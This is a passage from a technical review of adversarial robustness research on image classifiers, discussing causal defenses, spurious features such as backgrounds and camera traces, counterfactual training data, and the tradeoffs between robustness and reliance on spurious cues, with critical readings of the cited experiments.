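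CAMA also beat the baseline under FGSM and PGD, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 points. This extra gain doesn't measure robustness in the usual sense, because CAMA was fine-tuned on all the attacked test images after the attacker had finished, and the attacker had no chance to respond to the adjusted network. Ness and colleagues left fine-tuning out. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that gradient attacks depend on the label, which their definition of a valid manipulation doesn't allow. They say that their design excludes such attacks and leave them to future work.

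CausalAdv gives less reason to suspect gradient masking. Zhang, Gong and colleagues replaced the sum over random values of s with a formula, so their training loss has no random step. They ran the usual checks for masking only on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks lowered accuracy more, as expected without masking. Accuracy was 59.2% under FGSM, 51.8% under 20 steps of PGD and 48.1% under 100 steps. An attack aimed at their full training loss lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points more than ordinary PGD. With a larger network, CausalAdv kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.6% for plain adversarial training.

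The robustness of the bottleneck networks is more doubtful. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work in which part of such networks' apparent robustness came from misleading gradients. They argue that CausalIB avoids this problem because PGD reduces its accuracy more than FGSM does, and because accuracy falls to chance or below at very large perturbation budgets. Those checks rule out severe gradient masking, but a network could pass them and still misclassify many more digits under an attack that averages out its noise.

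*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2025) uses certification for images from new domains, where a network's certified robustness often shrinks, and attributes the loss to spurious correlations. This causal explanation is easier to defend for a change of domain than for an attack on a single MNIST digit, because correlations between background and label differ across domains, while the attack changes no such correlation in the data.

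### Causal filters under FGSM and PGD

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) uses causal reasoning to detect attacks on an already trained network. It is unrelated to the similarly named CausalAdv. CausAdv removes each filter in the last convolutional layer in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It defines a filter as causal if the probability drops, which means that the filter affects the network's output. A filter that counts vertical edges would therefore qualify even if the count were a spurious feature of the digit.

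CausAdv then compares the pattern of effects with that of a prototype, the image that the network most confidently assigns to the predicted class. On ImageNet photographs at ε = 8/255, Debbi found that FGSM turned many causal filters non-causal and vice versa, while PGD left the pattern close to the prototype's. A possible explanation is that PGD's many small steps reproduce the target class's usual features, while FGSM's single large step disturbs everything at once.

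The counts only partly support the contrast. Of 6,000 clean photographs, 4,211 had a pattern that matched the predicted class, which means the class's prototype was among the five most similar to the pattern. After targeted attacks, 514 matched for FGSM and 855 for PGD. After untargeted attacks, FGSM had slightly more matches than PGD (1,099 against 1,032). Nearly 30% of the clean photographs did not match, so the detector would raise many false alarms.

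On CIFAR-10 the difference was much larger, but it may have little to do with how the attacks work. Debbi counted the pictures for which more than 100 filters had no effect and found 8,997 among 10,000 clean pictures, 7,000 after untargeted PGD and 2,041 after untargeted FGSM. But PGD succeeded on only 1,049 of the pictures and FGSM on 6,618. Most of the PGD pictures probably resembled clean ones because the attack had failed. PGD did much worse than FGSM with the same budget, which is strange and suggests masked gradients or poor attack settings.

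Another result calls the measure into question. BIM, a close relative of PGD, left the ImageNet photographs with no causal filters, and CausAdv detected the attack every time. But the filters could also seem to have no effect because the network was extremely confident. Suppose removing a filter lowers the log-odds of the predicted class by 2. If the log-odds start at 2, the probability falls from 88% to 50%. If they start at 20, it falls by only about one part in a hundred million. An attack that runs until the network is almost certain would therefore appear to remove every causal feature. Recording the change in log-odds instead of probability would avoid this.

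Debbi did not test the detector on digits, but doubts that style-based methods such as CausalAdv can help much on datasets like MNIST, where style varies little. The small gains that Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured on MNIST are consistent with this doubt.

### Spurious features without a background

The standard example of a spurious feature in photographs is the background. On MNIST the background is black for every class, so it can't correlate with the label. If attacks on digits work through spurious features, those features must be in the digit itself. Candidates include stroke width, slant, the exact greys along stroke edges, and the resampling ripple that Yadav and Bottou found.

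The relabelling experiment fits this version of the causal claim. Zhang, Gong and colleagues point out that spurious features would let a network trained on wrongly labelled pictures do well on clean test images, as long as the same correlations hold in the test set. But perturbations containing faint features that belong to the digit, such as a weak trace of a missing stroke, would give the same result. Someone has to decide which features determine the label, and the choice is much less clear for the parts of a handwritten digit than for a bird and its background.

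Pixels that are black in every training image are a simpler case, and the adjustment formula shows why the causal claim has nothing to offer there. If s is the brightness of such a pixel, it has only one value in the data, so the sum has only one term:

P(Y|do(X)) = P(Y|X, s = 0) · 1

An ordinary classifier already estimates this. Adjustment does not constrain the network's output when an attacker sets s to 0.3, and in a fully connected network that output depends on leftover random weights. Nakkiran's black and white squares are a synthetic example of the same problem. Each square's colour determines its correct label and no other feature accompanies the colour, yet a network that has memorised some wrong labels is very easy to fool.

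Three of the four networks have some protection against this kind of attack, but not because they separate c and s. CausalAdv and DICE both include adversarial training, which brightens the constant pixels during training, so the weights on those pixels receive updates they otherwise wouldn't. CAMA scores reconstructions much as ABS does, so a bright corner should count against all ten digits about equally.

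## Training images changed to break a false correlation

Causal networks are designed to separate spurious features from causal ones inside the network. Researchers can instead change the training images so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. They can then attack one network trained on the original images and another trained on the changed images, and see whether the perturbations differ.

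### The same network trained on two sets of bottles

*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison with 3,090 photographs of the undersides of shampoo bottles. The task was to tell two manufacturers apart by small differences in how the batch code is printed, which even trained experts find hard to see. Each picture is cropped tightly around the code, with flat areas of plain plastic and no scenery. Four people took the photographs in one room under controlled lighting, using five phone models equally often for each manufacturer.

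They then created or avoided a link between phone and manufacturer by choosing which photographs to train on. For each selection, they fine-tuned a ResNet34 convolutional network already trained on ImageNet.

- The balanced set had both manufacturers' bottles from all five phones. Accuracy on test photographs was 97.4%.
- The partial set had both manufacturers' bottles, but only from an iPhone and a Samsung. Accuracy was 95.7%.
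- The disjoint set had manufacturer 1's bottles from the iPhone and Samsung, and manufacturer 2's from a Huawei and a Redmi. Accuracy was 50.5%, about what guessing would give.

The test photographs came from all five phones, with no link between phone and manufacturer. The disjoint network labelled every iPhone and Samsung picture "manufacturer 1" and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture "manufacturer 2", so it was right about half the time. The partial set was about as small as the disjoint one, so a shortage of photographs can't explain this result.

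Jackson and colleagues then attacked the balanced and disjoint networks. They altered photographs of manufacturer 2's bottles in small steps along the pixel gradient until the network classified them as manufacturer 1. Perturbations against the balanced network were concentrated on the batch code and other visible parts of the bottle, such as the plastic seam. Perturbations of the same photographs against the disjoint network formed pink and green bands in featureless areas and a rainbow-like band along the top edge. These bands appeared whichever photograph they attacked.

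The two networks had the same design and the same ImageNet training, so the difference in perturbations must come from the bottle photographs. The difference also matches what each network had to learn, because the manufacturers differ in the batch code, while a phone leaves traces all over a picture. When Jackson and colleagues trained networks to name the phone from random 32×32-pixel patches, ResNet34 was right 66.5% of the time and InceptionV3, another design, was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On average, the patch's position in the picture made no difference.

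Jackson and colleagues also narrowed down what those traces are. After they reduced each picture to black and white dots, ResNet34 could identify which phone took it only 22.9% of the time. Lens distortion would still have shifted the dots, so it is an unlikely cause. Random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness left accuracy at 99.2%, which makes overall colour unlikely too. A network trained on the left halves of pictures also recognised the phone from the right halves 99.2% of the time, so it had not memorised the fixed noise of each sensor. The most likely remaining explanation is processing inside the phone, such as sharpening and compression, though they don't consider this conclusive.

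The flat plastic here predicted the training label perfectly, so a perturbation that falls on flat background does not necessarily exploit unstructured directions. Calling a background perturbation unstructured requires first checking that the background is uninformative. MNIST's constant pixels are uninformative because they never vary, but most plain backgrounds in photographs would need further tests.

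The attack results are shown for only two photographs, as pictures without measurements. Nobody checked whether the pink and green bands resemble a real difference between the phones. Networks recognised the phones about equally well in greyscale, so colour cannot be the only signal. One could average the bands over many photographs, add the result to new ones and count how often the disjoint network's prediction changes.

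The experiment also doesn't show that balancing the data made the network harder to fool. Jackson and colleagues found successful perturbations for both networks but did not report how large they were. After the correlation was broken, the attack exploited the batch code instead of the phone's traces.

### Counterfactual digits

Photographing every combination of object and phone is practical for shampoo bottles but not for most datasets. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, generated the missing combinations instead. Their generator has three parts, which produce a mask m for the object's shape, a foreground f for its colour or texture, and a background b. It combines them pixel by pixel:

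x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

The shape, foreground texture and background each receive their own class label. If all three receive "3", the result resembles a training image of a 3, but if they receive "3", "7" and "0", the result is a 3 in the colour of 7s on the background of 0s. This is a counterfactual image, which changes an image in one chosen respect and keeps the rest. The MNIST version cuts each generated texture into patches and shuffles them to keep shape out of the foreground texture.

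Sauer and Geiger tested this on three versions of MNIST. In coloured MNIST, each digit class has its own stroke colour. In double-coloured MNIST, each class also has its own background colour. Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped textures on the digits and veined textures behind them. In the test images, colours and textures are random, so only the shape predicts the label. The table gives test accuracy.

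| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59.8% | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Learning not to learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| With counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Baseline accuracy on the training images was at least 99.5% in all three versions. The drop to about 10% means the networks trained on double-coloured and Wildlife MNIST had learned almost nothing usable about shape. Adding generated images that kept the correlation hardly helped, so the gain came from the new combinations and not just from having more images.

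Of the other two methods, invariant risk minimisation needs several training sets in which the correlation differs in strength, and it looks for rules that work equally well in all of them. It used two such sets for coloured MNIST and five for the other datasets. "Learning not to learn" needs to be told which feature is spurious, here colour, and trains the network to discard information about it.

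Sauer and Geiger had to decide in advance that shape determines the label. In an appendix, they showed how to check this choice if several training sets are available. The causal feature is the one whose classifier's accuracy does not depend on the strength of the correlation. They trained separate classifiers for shape, stroke colour and background colour, and tested them where the colours matched the label in 90%, 95% or 100% of images. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the background classifier's rose from 82.5% to 90.2%.

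The experiments included no gradient attacks, so these figures don't measure the effect of adversarial perturbations. Ordinary MNIST has no background colour to recombine, so a similar generator would have to vary a property of the digit itself, such as stroke width.

The method also worked on photographs, though less completely. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, Sauer and Geiger measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Counterfactual training reduced this background gap from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 95.6% to 94.2%.

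### Counterfactuals with the wrong label

The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn real classes from perturbed images with wrong labels. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated it with a different kind of perturbation. For an image x and a target class t, they looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

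‖x′ − x‖₂² + γ · L(x′, t) − τ · q(x′, t) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₀

The first two terms keep the change small and push the network towards the target class, as an ordinary attack does. The function q estimates how common images like x′ are in the target class, so subtracting it favours plausible images. The last term counts the altered pixels. The constants γ, τ and β set how much each term matters.

The experiments used photographs, not images with simple backgrounds. The main dataset, WaterBirds, consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes. In 95% of the training pictures, the bird appears in its usual scene. Water birds on land are the rarest combination, with 56 training pictures. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on altered images labelled with randomly chosen target classes, then tested it on unaltered photographs. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy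 on the combination of bird type and background that the network classifies least accurately.

| Training images | Test accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original, true labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| PGD, L2 | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| PGD, L∞ | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Counterfactuals without the plausibility and pixel-count terms | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

The training methods differ by less than 3 points in overall accuracy but by almost 20 in worst-group accuracy. Networks trained on PGD images relied on the background even more than the network trained on the original photographs. This fits the feature account, because with random targets the new network must have learned about backgrounds mainly from the perturbations. An attack towards "water bird" on a network that uses water as a cue should add faint features of water, which the next network can learn. PGD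 training also lowered worst-group accuracy on SpuCoAnimals, where big dogs are mostly photographed outdoors and small dogs indoors, from 65.6% to 56.1% under L2 and 57.5% under L∞.

It is less clear why the plausible counterfactuals helped. A plausible water bird in this dataset has water behind it, so the plausibility term alone might strengthen the false correlation. The pixel-count term could matter more, because changing a few pixels can alter a beak more easily than a whole lake. The comparison in the table removes both terms at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

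The ResNet-50 was pretrained and already had features for recognising birds, so a weak cue in the altered images may have been enough to connect those features to the labels. Random targets also allow robust features to leak into the training set, as Goh found in the original experiment. This leakage may be part of the benefit here if it favours features of the bird.

Sadiku and colleagues also trained networks on altered MNIST and FashionMNIST images, but those datasets have no labelled background groups for measuring reliance on a spurious feature. They found that retraining reduced reliance on water, but they did not attack any of the retrained networks to measure robustness.

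### Moving along strokes instead of pixels

An attack can also produce plausible images by searching only among them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, trained an autoencoder that represents each MNIST digit by 64 numbers, written z. Its decoder G turns these numbers back into a picture. Their attack changes z rather than the pixels:

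z ← z + η · ∇_z f(G(z))

where f is the classifier's output for the desired class and η is the step size. The steps continue until f reaches a chosen value.

In one example, a small convolutional network misread a 6 as a 0. As the attack raised the probability of "6", the stroke at the top left grew longer until the network classified the digit correctly. Other runs curled and extended the left prong of a 4 to make a 9, and squeezed the middle of a 0 to make an 8.

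A pixel attack on the same misread 6 would follow the gradient of the same classifier, but could brighten or darken any pixel separately. The chain rule shows the difference:

∇_z f(G(z)) = Jᵀ · ∇ₓf

The matrix J records how much each pixel of the decoded picture changes when each of the 64 numbers changes. If the classifier has a large leftover weight on a corner pixel, the pixel gradient is large there, and PGD will brighten the corner. But if the decoder always draws that corner black, that pixel's row in J is zero, and the latent attack leaves it unchanged. A faint scatter of grey dots also has little effect on the latent attack unless the decoder can draw something similar.

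The strokes are therefore readable partly because of the decoder's design. Goldwasser and Hooker also penalised it for using too much ink and for rough edges. This attack would probably produce digit-like pictures even against a classifier with very strange features, because the decoder can draw little else. The examples show which digit-like changes the classifier responds to, and a longer top stroke is a sensible reason to prefer "6" to "0", but they don't show that PGD uses the same feature.

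Many of these changes are also not adversarial perturbations. The attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, and once it has turned a 4 into a 9, "9" is the correct label. Shamir and colleagues' on-data attack was a closer test of vulnerability because it measured how far a digit had to move along its autoencoder's directions. Goldwasser and Hooker used their pictures to explain the classifier's errors and did not retrain it on those pictures.

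### When a spurious feature improves robustness

If spurious features were the source of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce a network's reliance on them. In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found the opposite for backgrounds in photographs. They added random noise either to the object or to its background and compared the resulting accuracies, a_fg and a_bg:

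relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where ā is the average of the two. If accuracy is 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background, the result is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A lower value means that the network depends relatively more on the background. Among the types of network tested, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values. They were also among the networks that lost most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey.

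Later that year, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offered an explanation based on linear regression. Suppose a model predicts a number Y as θ·X. The largest squared error an attacker can cause is

(|Y − θ·X| + ε · ‖θ‖_q)²

The norm ‖θ‖_q is the length of the weight vector for an L2 budget and the sum of the absolute weights for an L∞ budget. Adversarial training favours weights that keep this norm small, even if they fall on spurious features.

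For example, suppose Y equals a core feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ nearly always has the same value. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) predict almost equally well. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift the first prediction by ε but the second by only 0.71ε, because the budget is split between two features. Using the spurious feature therefore makes the model more robust. With an L∞ budget, splitting the weight equally doesn't help, because the attacker can change both features by ε. But if x₂ is three times as large as x₁, a weight of ⅓ on x₂ alone gives the same prediction, and the attacker can shift it by only ε/3.

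A plain coloured background is an extreme case of this. Suppose a classifier averages the red channel over 640 background pixels, and two classes differ by 0.5 in that average. An attacker has to shift the average by 0.25, which takes a perturbation with an L2 length of at least 0.25 × √640 = 6.3. Schott and colleagues typically needed a length of only 1.1 to fool a plain network on ordinary MNIST. A network that has learned background colours from double-coloured MNIST could therefore be harder to fool than one that has learned shapes, even though its accuracy falls to 10% when the colours are random.

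Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with L2 budgets and half with L∞ budgets. On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L∞ networks had a larger background gap than ordinarily trained networks. At the largest L2 budget, ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. For WaterBirds, they retrained only the last layer, which preserved the robust features from ImageNet. Breaking the usual pairing of bird and scene reduced accuracy more in all ten L2 networks and six of the L∞ networks than in the ordinarily trained ones.

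They also ran the reverse experiment, adding a spurious feature and measuring robustness. They slightly raised the red channel in most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes and the green channel in most pictures from the other five. The more closely the tint matched the class group, the higher the accuracy under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. The test pictures had the same correlation, so the model is only more robust while that correlation holds.

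These results contradict the claim that attacks exploit spurious features in general, but attacks may still exploit some of them. Moayeri and colleagues accept that the spurious features behind vulnerability in earlier work may differ from the backgrounds they studied. The effect of removing a spurious feature probably depends on its size and strength. A small perturbation may be able to imitate a faint phone trace, so removing the trace could reduce vulnerability. A background colour spread over hundreds of pixels is hard to reverse, so removing it could make the network rely on more fragile features. On ordinary MNIST, a robust but wrong feature would have to come from the digit, like the count of bright pixels that Tramèr and colleagues described.

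### Correcting for the background during adversarial training

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HICAT, a method meant to prevent this reliance. HICAT builds on inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to lower the loss and raise the network's confidence in the true class. Earlier methods trained a network to respond to attacked images as it does to these examples. Luo and colleagues found that the network's attention often shifted from the object to the background as its confidence rose.

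Removing every background would also cause problems. When they cut the backgrounds out of ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell sharply for some classes but rose for others. HICAT therefore subtracts only part of the background's contribution. If s is the list of class scores for the confident image and s_B the list for its background alone, the corrected scores are

s* = s − w · s_B, with w = (1 − g)/2

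A small network estimates g for each image, which ranges from −1 for a misleading background to 1 for a helpful one. Training then pushes the predictions for the attacked image towards s*. Another term in the loss penalizes scores that point in the same direction as s_B.

The table compares HICAT with UIAT and DHAT. UIAT uses inverse examples without a background correction. DHAT, an earlier method from the group that developed HICAT, always subtracts the whole background score. All three used the same network design, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

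| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94% | 52.17% | 62.64% | 40.18% |
| DHAT | 83.95% | 53.10% | 65.90% | 41.70% |
| HICAT | 85.92% | 54.56% | 67.12% | 42.85% |

Estimating w for each image seems to matter. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 52.99% with w fixed at 0.5 and 53.73% with one value per class. The gap between accuracy on attacked training images and attacked test images was 2.86 points for HICAT and 3.51 points for DHAT.

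But g may not measure what Luo and colleagues intend. Let d be the probability of the true class for the whole picture minus its probability for the background alone. The value that the small network learns to predict simplifies to

b = d / (|d| + ξ)

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is close to 1 whenever d is clearly positive. If the whole picture gives a probability of 90%, a background that gives 80% by itself and one that gives 1% both count as helpful, so HICAT would subtract almost nothing in either case. Yet a network that is 80% sure without seeing the object is relying heavily on the background.

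Luo and colleagues' evidence that HICAT reduces this reliance is accuracy under attack and Grad-CAM maps, which highlight the regions that influence a prediction. In the noise tests by Moayeri and colleagues, such maps aligned with the objects about equally well for all types of network, even though the networks differed greatly in sensitivity to the background. Luo and colleagues do not report testing HICAT on pictures with swapped backgrounds, as in ImageNet-9, which would be more direct.

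They also report results for MNIST, where HICAT scored 99.22% on clean digits and 95.16% under AutoAttack, compared with 93.70% under AutoAttack for DHAT. All the digits have a black background, so a false correlation with the background can't explain the gain. From the weakest of the four methods to the strongest, accuracy under AutoAttack rises in steps of 1.50, 0.93 and 1.46 points on MNIST, and by exactly the same amounts on CIFAR-10 and on the house numbers of SVHN. Separate training runs on three datasets this different would hardly ever agree to a hundredth of a point, so the MNIST and SVHN figures are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiments.

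Removing a spurious feature does not necessarily remove adversarial vulnerability, so each needs its own test. Double-coloured MNIST could be used to measure both on plain backgrounds. A researcher could train one network on the original coloured digits and another with Sauer and Geiger's counterfactuals, then test each with random colours and with PGD. The counterfactual network should do far better with random colours. If the calculation for coloured backgrounds is right, the network trained on the original digits should withstand larger perturbations than the counterfactual one as long as the colours still match the labels.
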